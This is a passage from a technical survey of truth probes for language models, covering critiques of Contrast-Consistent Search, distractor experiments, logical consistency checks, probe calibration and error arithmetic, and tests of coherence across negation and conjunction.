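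The theorems show that these probes exist as functions, but not that a weighted sum of activations can compute them or that training would find them. If there are far more training texts than weights, a linear probe can reproduce only a tiny share of all labellings. So the proof rules out one argument for CCS, that its loss singles out truth, but truth may still be the feature a linear probe finds most easily. In a post about the paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues reply that the burden of proof is on those who think linear probes find knowledge, since nobody has shown why they should find it and not many other things.

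### Bananas, sheds and Alice

The experiments, now mainly of historical interest, used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model from 2022, and two 11-billion-parameter versions of Google's T5. In the first experiment, the researchers used prompts asking whether a film review was positive or negative. They added "Banana" to a random half and "Shed" to the rest, with the same word in both texts of each contrast pair. They then trained 50 CCS probes that differed only in their random starting weights.

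The probes for Chinchilla classified the reviews well without the extra words. Adding the words lowered their accuracy to about 50%, which is chance, and many of the probes instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy.

Both texts of a pair contain the same word, so a linear probe cannot separate them by the word alone. It can probably do this because the model stores the combination of word and ending as a separate direction. Suppose the value along this direction is 1 for "positive" with "Banana" and for "negative" with "Shed", and −1 for the other two combinations. Half the texts with each ending then have 1 and half have −1. Both endings average 0, so the normalisation step that removes the difference between endings leaves this direction unchanged. In the discussion under Farquhar and colleagues' post, one of the researchers reports seeing this pattern in visualisations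 that are not in the paper, but says it is speculation that the pattern occurs more widely.

That a direction like this passes the test doesn't explain why the search prefers it to truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* offers a reason. Let X and Y be the values of a pair's two texts along some direction, and let E stand for the average over all pairs. Normalisation makes E(X) and E(Y) zero, so the variance of the difference is

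Var(X − Y) = E(X²) + E(Y²) − 2E(XY)

The first two terms are large when the values lie far from zero, which tends to lower the confidence loss. The last term adds to the total when X and Y have opposite signs, which tends to lower the consistency loss. The direction along which the pairs differ most therefore tends to have a low CCS loss, whatever it represents.

This also explains why CCS behaves so much like principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction of greatest variance without using logic. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods agreed more often than their accuracies alone would predict. The consistency rule seems to add little once a researcher has built the contrast pairs.

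The second experiment replaced the random words with an opinion. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and then included "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that each text now contained "positive" or "negative" twice, and the probes may only have detected whether the two words matched. The result therefore does not show that CCS had found Alice's beliefs.

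A third experiment is harder to explain this way. Its prompt showed Alice sorting texts by topic and, because she disliked capitalism, always giving the wrong answer for texts about companies. The prompt contained no opinion on the final text. Almost half of the CCS probes for Chinchilla still gave Alice's wrong answer for companies, while doing well on other topics. PCA and a simple clustering method mostly gave the right answer, and so did all the methods on the version of T5 trained to follow instructions.

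In later replications on open models such as Mistral-7B, *Cluster-norm* found weaker effects. Random words again reduced CCS to near chance. Alice's stated opinion also lowered its accuracy, to 56%, but few of the Mistral probes followed that opinion. *Cluster-norm* could not reproduce the failure on the topic-sorting data with any of three models. CCS is clearly easy to disrupt with irrelevant text, but how often its probes track a character's view is much less certain.

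### How many labellings survive more relations

CCS checks only negation. Checking more relations rules out more combinations of answers, but it can still leave false ones. The dog, mammal and reptile readings for a photograph are each yes or no, so they can combine in eight ways. "Every dog is a mammal" rules out the two combinations with dog but not mammal, and "nothing is both a mammal and a reptile" rules out the two with both mammal and reptile. The remaining four describe a dog, a cat, an iguana and a sparrow, and only one of them is true of a given photograph.

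The two constraints supply one of the three bits needed to determine the verdicts on each photograph, which leaves four labellings that pass. Adding photographs doesn't help, because the constraints don't link one photograph to another. Ten photographs have 4¹⁰ labellings that pass, or about a million.

Stricter rules eliminate more combinations of verdicts, but they still leave more than one. If an animal must belong to exactly one of ten kinds, only 10 of the 1,024 combinations pass, but the rule doesn't help in choosing among the ten kinds. A rule that holds for every animal can't be used to identify the one in the picture, and adding more rules of this sort doesn't change that. Farquhar and colleagues' first theorem amounts to the same count for negation. A question and its opposite can be labelled in four ways, two of which pass, so N such pairs have 2ᴺ consistent labellings.

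Checking more relations does help rule out arbitrary features. Suppose each statement has either "Banana" or "Shed" added at random, and a probe labels the "Banana" statements true and the "Shed" statements false. If one statement implies another, the probe violates the implication when the first has "Banana" and the second has "Shed", which happens a quarter of the time. The chance that it satisfies 20 separate implications is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. Farquhar and colleagues likewise expect that methods with more consistency checks could avoid such distractions.

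Other people's beliefs are a harder problem. Someone who thinks that dolphins are fish can also say that dolphins are not mammals and that some fish breathe air, without contradicting themselves. Representing such beliefs helps a language model predict what the people who hold them will write. Farquhar and colleagues mention superstitions and the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people. Real people contradict themselves, so a strict enough check might expose some of these. But Farquhar and colleagues' post also describes a capable model that simulates an agent almost identical to itself and wrong only about the point in question. Such an agent's beliefs could pass every check that the model's own beliefs pass.

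How much this matters depends on how many such features there are. Burns hoped there would be few enough for researchers to examine one by one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, since models can represent very many features and some may appear only with particular prompts. They also see no objective way to tell which feature is the model's own knowledge, even if there are only a few.

There isn't much evidence on either side. The DeepMind team built a set of claims on which a political stance was associated with mistaken beliefs, hoping to show that CCS could report those beliefs, but the resulting probes were inconsistent and had low accuracy. Most of the team still gave a 90% to 95% probability to their hypothesis that CCS can pick up other entities' beliefs, and one member gave it 75%. They were more than 95% confident that CCS itself would not directly help alignment, and about 70%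 confident that the wider family of consistency methods would not either.

One commenter on the post makes the more basic objection that a model trained only to predict human text, such as Chinchilla, may have no beliefs apart from those of the people it simulates. If so, the model had no view of its own for CCS to miss. Farquhar and colleagues say they would change their minds if someone showed that a model stores its own knowledge differently from simulated knowledge. Logical checks cannot show this, because it is a question about mechanism.

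### Telling truth from its reverse

CCS can't identify which of its two groups of statements is true, and no other negation check can either. If p(A) and p(not A) add up to 1, then so do 1 − p(A) and 1 − p(not A).

Containment and mutual exclusion don't have this symmetry. If a is the reading for "dog" and b the reading for "mammal", containment requires a ≤ b. Reversing both readings gives 1 − a and 1 − b, which satisfy containment only if b ≤ a, so the probe and its reverse can both pass only if a and b are equal. Mutual exclusion requires two readings to add up to at most 1. The reversed readings meet this requirement only if the originals add up to at least 1, so both versions can pass only if the sum is exactly 1.

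The two rules together can therefore pick out the right way round, but only with the right examples, as the four surviving combinations show.

| Animal | True verdicts (dog, mammal, reptile) | Reversed verdicts | Rule that the reversed verdicts break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | yes, yes, no | no, no, yes | None |
| Cat | no, yes, no | yes, no, yes | Every dog is a mammal |
| Iguana | no, no, yes | yes, yes, no | None |
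| Sparrow | no, no, no | yes, yes, yes | Nothing is both a mammal and a reptile |

Reversing every verdict on a dog gives the correct verdicts for an iguana, and vice versa. A collection of only dogs and iguanas therefore can't show whether the verdicts are reversed, but a single cat or sparrow can if the readings are accurate. With noisy probes, one would count violations over many pictures for both the original and reversed verdicts, then keep the version with fewer. Exclusivity in the sense of "exactly one of two" doesn't help, because swapping both verdicts still leaves exactly one "yes".

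This argument follows directly from the inequalities. Only a special case seems to have been published, in which Burns and colleagues propose using statements joined by "and". Since "A and B" implies A, their method is a containment check, and it breaks the symmetry for the same reason.

Using the consistency check to choose between a probe and its reverse has little practical benefit. The choice requires only one bit of information for the whole probe, and a few questions with known answers would provide it just as well. The check also can't rule out the beliefs of someone who thinks dolphins are fish, because those beliefs aren't reversed.

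### Harder tests in 2026

Most tests of unsupervised methods have used tidy data, with equal numbers of true and false statements and no obvious distractions. In early 2026, Canavan and colleagues built datasets that lack these advantages, using Meta's Llama 3.1 models without chat training. They named three challenges: features more prominent than truth, training sets with mostly one kind of answer, and questions with no definite answer.

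They compared several ways of getting answers:

- asking the model directly;
- bootstrapping, the simpler relative of internal coherence maximization mentioned earlier;
- CCS and PCA probes;
- an "easy-to-hard" probe, trained with labels on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger and then applied to the hard task.

The researchers treated the scores of probes and prompts that used the correct labels as a ceiling. They also used correct answers to decide which end of each unsupervised probe's direction meant "true", so those probes' scores are somewhat inflated.

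For the first challenge, they took school mathematics problems from the GSM8K collection, each with one correct and one incorrect solution, and had the model judge which was correct. They then added a feature unrelated to correctness: a remark that a professor had given one of the two answers, or extra punctuation or a change of tense in one solution. They also used two collections of real comments, each with two competing properties, and asked for one of those properties in the prompt.

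| Challenge | Change to the data | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent feature | Professor agrees with one solution | Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points |
| Prominent feature | Extra punctuation | Most stayed within 5 points |
| Prominent feature | Different tense | Most stayed within 2 points |
| Prominent feature | Political statements, prompt asks about factual accuracy | Almost all methods matched political leaning better |
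| Prominent feature | News comments, prompt asks about sexual content | Almost all matched toxicity about as well or better |
| Unbalanced training set | Only correct solutions | CCS and PCA clearly worse |
| Unbalanced training set | Only incorrect solutions | CCS and PCA about as good or better |
| No definite answer | Mathematics mixed with political opinions | No method was much more confident about mathematics |

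The first three rows suggest that the damage depends on how prominent the feature is, though Canavan and colleagues did not measure prominence separately. The political statements are more worrying because nobody inserted anything into them. Every method found political leaning when the model was prompted for it. The easy-to-hard probe, which was trained without political labels, found it even when the model was prompted for factual accuracy.

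For the third challenge, the researchers mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions that are neither correct nor incorrect, and used the larger Llama model, with 70 billion parameters. A good method should give extreme scores to the mathematics and middling scores to the opinions. To measure this, they computed how much of the variance of all the scores comes from variation among the mathematics scores:

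relative confidence = ½Var(M) / [½Var(M) + ½Var(P) + ¼(m − p)²]

Here M and P are the scores for mathematics and politics, and m and p are their averages. Suppose half the mathematics solutions score 1 and half score −1. If every political opinion scores 0, the relative confidence is 100%. If the opinions are also split between 1 and −1, it falls to 50%. If every opinion scores 4, it falls to 11%, because the method has mostly separated mathematics from politics.

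No unsupervised or easy-to-hard method reached 60%, although some were good at ranking correct solutions above incorrect ones. A summary of the study, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), describes two kinds of failure. Some unsupervised techniques, such as CCS, learned to tell mathematics from politics. Bootstrapping ended up labelling all the politically liberal answers correct. Those labels may well be consistent with one another, in which case a consistency check would not reject them. The researchers admit that the mixture of subjects is artificial, and it makes the first kind of failure more likely than a single subject would.

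### Clusters, ensembles and easy labels

The *Cluster-norm* method tries to remove distracting features before the search begins. It averages the activations of each pair's two texts, clusters these averages, and normalises each cluster separately. Each average combines one true text and one false one, regardless of which is which, so clustering by it should not erase truth. In the banana example, all the "positive" texts in the "Banana" cluster have the value 1 along the distracting direction, so subtracting the cluster's average leaves 0.

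On Mistral-7B, this worked well for CCS with the inserted words and opinions.

| Test | CCS | CCS with clusters | PCA | PCA with clusters | Probe trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Alice's stated opinion | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Common misconceptions, plain prompt | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Common misconceptions, "Professor Smith" prompt | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

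The last two rows show a problem that clustering did not address. The second prompt presents the answers as those of a careful professor, and this alone raised the accuracy of CCS by about 10 points. If a probe read the model's own knowledge, its accuracy should not depend on whom the prompt credits with the answers. The researchers say that their method doesn't separate what a model knows from what a simulated character knows.

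Clustering also failed to carry over to the newer tests. When Canavan and colleagues tried it on the mathematics problems with the professor's remark, it did not appreciably improve CCS or PCA. This may be because Alice's opinion came in only two forms, so it split neatly into two groups, while the professor named a different number for each problem.

They also tried two repairs of their own. The first combines many probes into an ensemble, in the hope that at least some of them track truth. They used 128 or 256 directions, either random or the leading PCA directions. One version takes a majority vote and flips any probe that disagrees with the current majority on more than half the examples. The other gives the most weight to the probes that do best on the easy statements about numbers. A probe with an AUC of 0.9 on those statements counts about 20 times as much as one with 0.6.

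The second repair trains a single probe with both the CCS loss on the hard unlabelled questions and a supervised loss on the easy labelled ones. The unsupervised loss is meant to find concepts that matter for the hard task, and the labels are meant to exclude the wrong ones.

Both repairs helped in some cases. Ensembles of PCA probes were the only methods that tracked factual accuracy more closely than political leaning on the political statements. They did no better than the other methods on the news comments, and neither repair fixed the overconfidence about political opinions. The comparison did not include methods that fine-tune the model or checks on logical relations richer than negation, so it remains untested whether containment and exclusion would have helped on these datasets.

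Unlike the logical rules, easy labels depend on how things actually are, but they can only exclude a probe that gets the easy questions wrong. They exclude one that tracks the word "Banana", for example, because it will fail on questions about which of two numbers is larger. But a probe that tracks the opinions of a well-informed person with one mistaken theory will pass, and the labels cannot expose the mistake unless someone already knows the right answer to a question it affects.

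## How a probe can produce violations that the model does not have

When probe readings break a logical rule, at least one reading is wrong, but the error may come from the probe rather than the model. Suppose a network represents dogs and mammals perfectly, and two separately trained probes each miss 5% of the cases where their concept applies. On a photograph of a dog, the readings break the rule "every dog is a mammal" when the dog probe is right and the mammal probe is wrong. If the probes err independently, this happens for 0.95 × 0.05 = 4.75% of dog photographs.

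### The arithmetic of probe error

The rate also depends on what the photographs show. Suppose each probe wrongly gives a yes in 5% of the cases where its concept does not apply.

| Photograph | What breaks the rule | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | The mammal probe misses | 0.95 × 0.05 = 4.75% |
| Cat | The dog probe gives a false yes and the mammal probe misses | 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% |
| Chair | The dog probe gives a false yes and the mammal probe is right | 0.05 × 0.95 = 4.75% |

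The chairs inflate the conditional violation rate, which counts only the cases where the first part of a rule holds. In a collection with 1% dogs, 9% cats and 90% chairs, the dog probe is positive for 5.9% of the photographs, most of which show chairs. About 74% of those positives break the rule, so the rate would be high even for a network that never breaks it. Researchers can avoid this by selecting photographs that actually show dogs, but they then need labels.

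Small error rates also add up over many rules. Suppose ten separate implications apply to an input, and independent probes test each one with a 4.75% chance of a false violation. A network that obeys all ten will still appear to violate at least one about 39% of the time (1 − 0.9525¹⁰).

Real probes rarely err independently, because a blurred photograph is likely to mislead both. If ρ is the correlation between the two probes' misses on dog photographs, the violation rate is

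0.05 × 0.95 × (1 − ρ)

This gives 4.75% for ρ = 0, about 2.4% for ρ = 0.5, and 0 for ρ = 1. Two pairs of probes with the same accuracy can therefore have very different violation rates, and a low rate may only mean that the probes make their errors on the same inputs.

Subtracting the expected probe errors does not isolate the network's own violations, because researchers measure a probe's miss rate against what the photograph shows rather than what the network represents. If the network mistakes a dog for a rug and the mammal probe correctly reads "not a mammal", this counts as a probe error. The 5% miss rate therefore includes the network's errors as well as the probe's.

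### Calibration and thresholds

Badly calibrated probes can break a rule without misclassifying anything. Suppose the activations support a probability of 0.90 for "dog" and 0.95 for "mammal". An underconfident mammal probe that halves the log odds, from 2.94 to 1.47, gives 0.81. This is 0.09 below the reading for "dog", which violates containment. Schwalbe and colleagues measured calibration gaps in their body-part probes that were large enough to cause violations of this size.

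A misplaced threshold can produce more violations. Suppose a mammal probe gives raw scores of 2 for mammals and −2 for everything else in its training data, but all its scores are 2.5 lower in a new collection. Mammals now score −0.5 and everything else scores −4.5. The probe still separates the two groups perfectly, but with the threshold at 0 it classifies every dog as a non-mammal. Moving the threshold to −2.5 removes all the violations.

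*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) found a shift of this kind in a truth probe trained on plain statements. When the researchers put similar statements into a chat format, the probe's direction still worked but its offset changed, so they report the gap between groups of statements instead of absolute values.

That solution works only for some constraints. If one truth probe scores both statements, shifting both scores by the same amount preserves their order, so the shift cannot break containment. But it can break the negation rule, which requires the probabilities of a statement and its negation to add up to 1. Raw scores of 2.2 and −2.2 give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, which satisfy the rule. If both scores fall by 1, the probabilities become 0.77 and 0.04, which add up to 0.81, a violation of 0.19.

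### Probes trained on different data

A probe that works well on its training data may fail on the statements in a consistency check. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained linear probes on seven datasets to predict whether a language model's answer was correct. Probes trained on one general-knowledge dataset often worked on another, but most transferred poorly between subjects such as biology and mathematics. If a change of subject raises the miss rate of the probe for B from 5% to 30%, the expected violation rate for a true pair rises from 4.75% to 28.5%.

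Probes can even transfer worse than chance. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes trained on questions about common misconceptions had an AUC of 0.18 to 0.47 on HaluEval, another test of correctness. Probes trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99, so the activations did contain the information. Training on several datasets together improved transfer to other collections by more than 20 percentage points in the chat models tested. But this does not reliably fix the problem, since Azizian and colleagues also trained on mixtures and still found large drops on the dataset they left out.

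A probe's results can also depend on the prompt. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) compared probes trained on bare statements with probes trained on the same statements plus an instruction to judge whether they were correct. For simple facts, the two probes' directions were almost at right angles in the early and middle layers. Differently worded instructions led to similar directions. Schouten and colleagues found that adding premises before a statement can also change the probe's reading of it.

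But a low cosine between two probes does not prove that they measure different things. Suppose two probes have weights (1, 5) and (1, −5), and the second activation is always 0. The cosine is −0.92, but both probes always give the same score. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) weights the cosine by how the activations vary. The weighted cosine predicted almost perfectly how well a probe transferred, while the plain cosine had a correlation of only 0.59 with transfer in Azizian and colleagues' tests.

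### Statements that are neither true nor false

Most truth probes have only two answers, which creates a problem for statements such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Both places are invented, so a language model should have little support for the statement or its negation. A probe that measured support might correctly give 0.1 for each, but this would count as a violation of 0.8 under the negation rule.

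The error comes from treating a measure of support as a probability of truth, not from the rule. A model with no settled view can still satisfy the rule by giving each statement a probability of 0.5.

In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) designed a probe that classifies statements as true, false or neither. They criticise earlier probing work for assuming that truth and falsehood are opposite ends of one axis, that human labels match what a model has learned, and that the last token carries the signal. For example, "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model that never encountered Bissau in training may have no information either way. Ordinary probes also gave confident readings for words such as "the" and "city" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia", although nothing before "Latvia" settles whether the statement is true.

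Their probe, sAwMIL, looks at every token in a sentence. For each of the three answers, training has three steps:

1. Fit a linear classifier on the assumption that at least one token in each sentence with that answer carries the signal.
2. Label a token as positive if it scores highly and lies in the part of the sentence that settles its truth. Label all other tokens as negative.
3. Train a new linear classifier on these token labels.

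The researchers then combine the three scores into probabilities and apply conformal prediction, which uses held-out labelled examples to set cut-offs. This method returns a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. If the set contains both "true" and "neither", the probe's scores are not enough to rule out either answer.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested this on 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, using statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. Two-way probes often confidently classified invented statements as true or false, even when conformal prediction allowed them to abstain. The new probe was more accurate and transferred better between subjects.

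The directions for "true" and "false" were also not exact opposites. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad measured this with the effective rank, which is 1 if both directions lie on one axis and 2 if they are unrelated. It averaged 1.93 for their probe, and they conclude that language models do not encode truth and falsehood symmetrically.

However, three-way training can produce this result by itself. Suppose true statements lie at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and invented ones at (0, 1), so that truth and falsehood are exact opposites. The widest-margin classifier that separates true statements from both other groups has the direction (1, −1), and the one for false statements has the direction (−1, −1). These directions are at right angles rather than opposite. The finding is good evidence that a two-way probe is unsuitable for statements about unknown things, but weaker evidence of an asymmetry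 in the models.

### Changing the definition of truth

If researchers keep the activations fixed and change only the training labels, any change in the readings must come from the probe. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) did this in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*. They trained the sAwMIL probe to separate true statements from all others. They then relabeled other statements as true, retrained the probe, and counted how many true statements it no longer classified as true. The table shows these losses as a share of all true test statements, using the figures the study first reported in November 2025.

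| Statements added to the "true" group | Cities | Medicines | Word meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, such as a city called Norminsk | 2.1% | 4.5% | 32.7% |
| Fictional, such as Bikini Bottom | 0.4% | 0.6% | 4.1% |
| Random noise in place of activations | 1.8% | 0.9% | 2.6% |

Dies, Maynard and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar content destabilises a model's beliefs. But the model stayed the same throughout, and for cities, noise had almost as large an effect as invented statements. A July 2026 revision, with 21 models and more invented statements, reports losses below 2%, 4% and 8% in the three subjects. The 32.7% figure therefore seems to depend heavily on how the researchers set up the test.

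Retraining the probe can also create violations. If retraining changes the reading for "Surat is in Asia" to "not true" but leaves "Surat is in India" as "true", the two readings violate containment even though the model hasn't changed.

### When the labels supply the relation

Probes can also make a model seem to follow logical relations more closely than it does. Suppose a network detects dogs, cats and horses separately and has no shared representation of mammals. A researcher trains a mammal probe on photographs of all three, labelled "mammal". The probe can learn to add up the three detectors. It then classifies every dog as a mammal, so containment holds perfectly, but the relation came from the researcher's labels.

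The same probe could learn a meaningless category. If the researcher labelled dogs, robins and oaks as "blickets", the readings would obey "every dog is a blicket" just as well. This comparison applies the idea of control tasks, which Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*.

Their example was tagging words as nouns, verbs and so on. For the control task, they randomly gave each distinct word one of the same 45 tags and used that tag wherever the word appeared. The random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can get them right only by memorising which word has which tag. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

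| Probe on the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The small neural network gained 0.1 points on the real task but was far better at memorising, so its success shows much less about ELMo. Restricting it to ten hidden units raised selectivity to 16.6 with hardly any loss of accuracy.

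*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that the control task doesn't isolate the probe's own ability, because the random tags depend on which word is present and the activations may make the word easy to identify. This is less of a problem for a containment check. If the "blicket" rule holds as well as the mammal rule, the activations identify the animals well enough for the probe to learn either rule from its labels, so passing the mammal rule is no evidence of a stored hierarchy.

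A control should test for the shortcut a researcher suspects the probe is using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on activations from different positions in a model's written reasoning to predict whether copying an activation into another run restores the right answer. Copying works more often for early positions, so a probe could partly succeed by detecting position. One control gives all activations from a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. The real probes beat the second control by about 0.26 to 0.28 in AUC on average, so position alone could not explain their success.

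### Tests for telling the two apart

Several tests help to locate the source of a violation, or of a suspiciously clean result.

| Test | Result that suggests the probe is responsible | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Several types of probe | Only one type shows the violation | Similar designs share errors |
| Several wordings | The violation averages out | A steady bias survives averaging |
| Random networks or shuffled labels | They give much the same result | The input alone may contain the answer |
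| Held-out relations | The rule fails for cases left out of training | The new cases may simply be harder to read |
| Interventions | Changing the reading leaves the output the same | The network may have a backup route |

Agreement between probe types is stronger evidence that a violation is in the model if the probes' designs differ. On Llama 3.1 8B, *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that two truth probes, TTPD and the mass-mean probe, had similar output distributions and calibration curves. If both show a violation of the same size, the second adds little evidence.

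In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) uses rewording to separate noise from lasting incoherence in models' stated probabilities, and the method should also work for probes. Suppose p(A) exceeds p(B) by 0.3 in one wording and 0.1 in another, but is 0.1 below p(B) in a third. The average excess is 0.1 and the variance is 0.04. Averaging three noisy values cuts the variance to a third, about 0.013, which is more than the square of the average excess, 0.01. Noise could therefore explain the whole violation. Potash averages this calculation over many items, because three wordings of one item provide little evidence.

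Random networks are a demanding baseline for probes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) trained sentiment probes on BERT and on 100 copies with random weights. Probes on every layer of the real BERT did better than chance, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on the random copies. The same comparison would work for violation rates. If none of 100 random networks had as few violations as the trained one, the p-value would be 1/101, or about 0.01.

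A probe's score also depends on how much the input can predict. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) compares each score with a floor, which is what simple features of the input predict, and a ceiling, which is what the whole input can predict. In one experiment, new data reduced a probe's score from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe still recovered about 80% of the range between floor and ceiling. A rise in violations on unfamiliar data may likewise mean that the inputs are less informative, not that the representation is worse.

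To test held-out relations, a researcher could train the mammal probe without horses and check whether it classifies horses as mammals. If it does, the activations for horses share something with those for dogs and cats that the labels did not supply. If it doesn't, the network may lack the relation, or the probe may have relied on features that only dogs and cats have. Sparse autoencoders need a separate check for feature absorption, in which a narrow feature takes the place of a broader one.

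Interventions test whether the network uses what a probe reads. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad pushed activations along each probe's "true" direction and compared the effect on a sentence's correct ending with the effect on a random ending of the same length. The standardised difference was 0.44 for their three-way probe, 0.41 for TTPD and 0.16 for a simple probe based on class averages. TTPD transferred poorly to new subjects, so a direction can affect the output and still give unreliable readings.

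### Concepts without a causal link

Lovering and Pavlick (2022) combined several of these tests in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*. They made simple pictures in 18 classes with invented names. Each class combines a layout, a shape and a type of outline. For example, a "dax" always has ovals in a horizontal row with clean edges, so by definition the set of "dax" pictures is contained in the set of horizontal ones.

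They tested five image networks, three of them pretrained, and used linear classifiers to read both the class and its properties:

- **Grounding:** Changing a property in the picture should change the predicted class. The networks named about 98% of the test pictures correctly, but did worse when colour had been a misleading clue in training.
- **Reuse:** A property probe should work in new combinations. Probes that had seen each property in only one class were right about 75% of the time on unseen classes, and those with more varied training did better.
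- **Modularity:** Removing one property from the activations should leave the others readable. This mostly worked.
- **Causality:** Removing a property should stop the classifier from telling apart classes that differ only in that property. All five networks failed.

After the researchers removed the layout direction, the layout probe was about as accurate as guessing, but the predicted class still had the right layout far more often than chance. For many pictures, the readings must therefore have been "dax" and "not horizontal", which breaks the rule, even though the activations still contained the information needed to recognise a "dax". The property probe and the class predictor relied on different parts of the activations.

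This shows why correlational tests are not enough, but it doesn't prove that the networks lack a causal link between a class and its properties. The removal method deletes one linear direction at a time, and deleting more directions damaged all the properties together. The networks may also store a property twice. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example in which a network copies its input to two units and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Deleting one unit doesn't change the output, although that unit is connected to the output and could produce it alone.

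Lovering and Pavlick also looked for the link across layers. Probes could read the properties at earlier layers than the classes, and the property probes' combined error rates roughly matched those of the class predictions. But in most networks, the two made different mistakes on individual pictures until the final layer. Lovering and Pavlick consider this inconclusive, since two guessing classifiers will disagree even if they depend on the same information.

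## Whether truth probes stay coherent across related statements

A truth probe can be very accurate on simple statements and still give contradictory results on related ones. If it classifies "the earth orbits the sun" as true, it should classify the negation as false, and adding an irrelevant sentence before either statement should not change the result. Several groups have tested this, with results ranging from complete failure to near-perfect coherence. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what they measured.

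### Negation, "and" and "or"

As mentioned earlier, Azaria and Mitchell's probes failed on negated sentences. Levinstein and Herrmann reported this in *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, after rebuilding the probes, which are small neural networks, for Meta's LLaMA 30b. Of six probes trained on affirmative statements and tested on negated ones, five did worse than chance.

A probe that partly ignored the word "not" could do this, because it would often classify a statement and its negation the same way. The probes improved surprisingly little on negated scientific facts when the training data also included the affirmative version of every test statement and 550 labelled negations about companies. Levinstein and Herrmann therefore think the probes had probably not found a representation of truth.

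They also trained Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) probes on pairs of statements and their negations. The linear probes reached a loss of 0.002 to 0.004, but their accuracy was only 53% to 56%, and CCS accuracy cannot fall below 50% because it counts the better of two labellings. A loss of 0.003 means that a probe's two outputs for a pair typically added up to within about 0.05 of 1. The probes were almost perfectly coherent on negation but carried almost no information about truth. Farquhar and colleagues proved that such probes can exist, and CCS training found some in this experiment.

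All these probes read late layers. Readers of the post objected that the middle layers carry more conceptual information, and one reported that the best probe for a later Llama model was at layer 22 of 80.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* disputes Levinstein and Herrmann's diagnosis and attributes the inconsistency to the language model itself. It trained four types of probe on affirmative statements about six topics, such as cities and chemical elements, and tested them on the negated versions. The probes generalized to negation on no topics for Llama 2 7B, four for both Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B, five for Llama 3.1 70B, and all six for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B. The type of probe made almost no difference from Llama 2 13B Chat upwards.

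The same probe designs failed on one model and worked on another, so the model matters. A control with random weights also suggests that the probes detect something the model learned in training. On statements about animals, the probes' AUC was 0.50 to 0.58 for a randomised Llama 3.1 8B and 1.0 for the trained one.

But model size doesn't fully explain Levinstein and Herrmann's result, because LLaMA 30b is larger than Llama 2 13B, for which the probes worked on most topics. The use of late layers may partly explain it. Layer choice may also have affected the results for Llama 2 7B, the weakest model. True and false statements separated clearly at its chosen layer for only one of the six topics.

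The standard for success was also low, since any AUC above 0.5 counted. Even a perfect AUC doesn't imply coherence, because AUC depends only on how the probe ranks statements. Suppose a probe assigns a probability of 0.9 to every true negated statement and 0.7 to every false one, which gives it an AUC of 1 on negated statements. If it also assigns 0.9 to a true affirmative statement, the probabilities of that statement and its false negation add up to 1.6 instead of 1.

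The same problem affects the tests on statements joined by "and" or "or". For Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on single statements had an AUC above 0.5 on both kinds of combination, with better results for "and" on three topics. Accuracy again rose with the model's general capability. According to the study, a model has to work out the truth of each part and then apply the logical operator. But a probe that only averaged the truth of the two parts would also have an AUC above 0.5.

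| Parts that are true | Averaged reading | "A and B" | "A or B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | True | True |
| One | 0.5 | False | True |
| Neither | 0 | False | False |

Suppose a probe reads 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones, and its reading for a combined statement is the average of the readings for the two parts. For "and", true combinations score 1 and false ones at most 0.5. For "or", true combinations score at least 0.5 and false ones 0. The AUC is 1 in both cases, even though the average ignores which word joins the parts. A coherence check would catch this flaw. If A is false and B is true, the probe reads 0.5 for "A and B" and 0 for A, although a conjunction cannot be more probable than either of its parts.

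### How a premise should change a reading

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested how a probe's reading for one statement depends on the sentences before it. In one of their examples, the premise is "December is during the winter for New York" and the hypothesis is "In New York, days are shortest in December". The text can call the premise correct or incorrect. How the reading for the hypothesis should respond depends on which of three kinds of belief the probe has found:

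- A prior belief, P(H), ignores the context.
- A conditional belief, P(H | q), takes what the context asserts as true.
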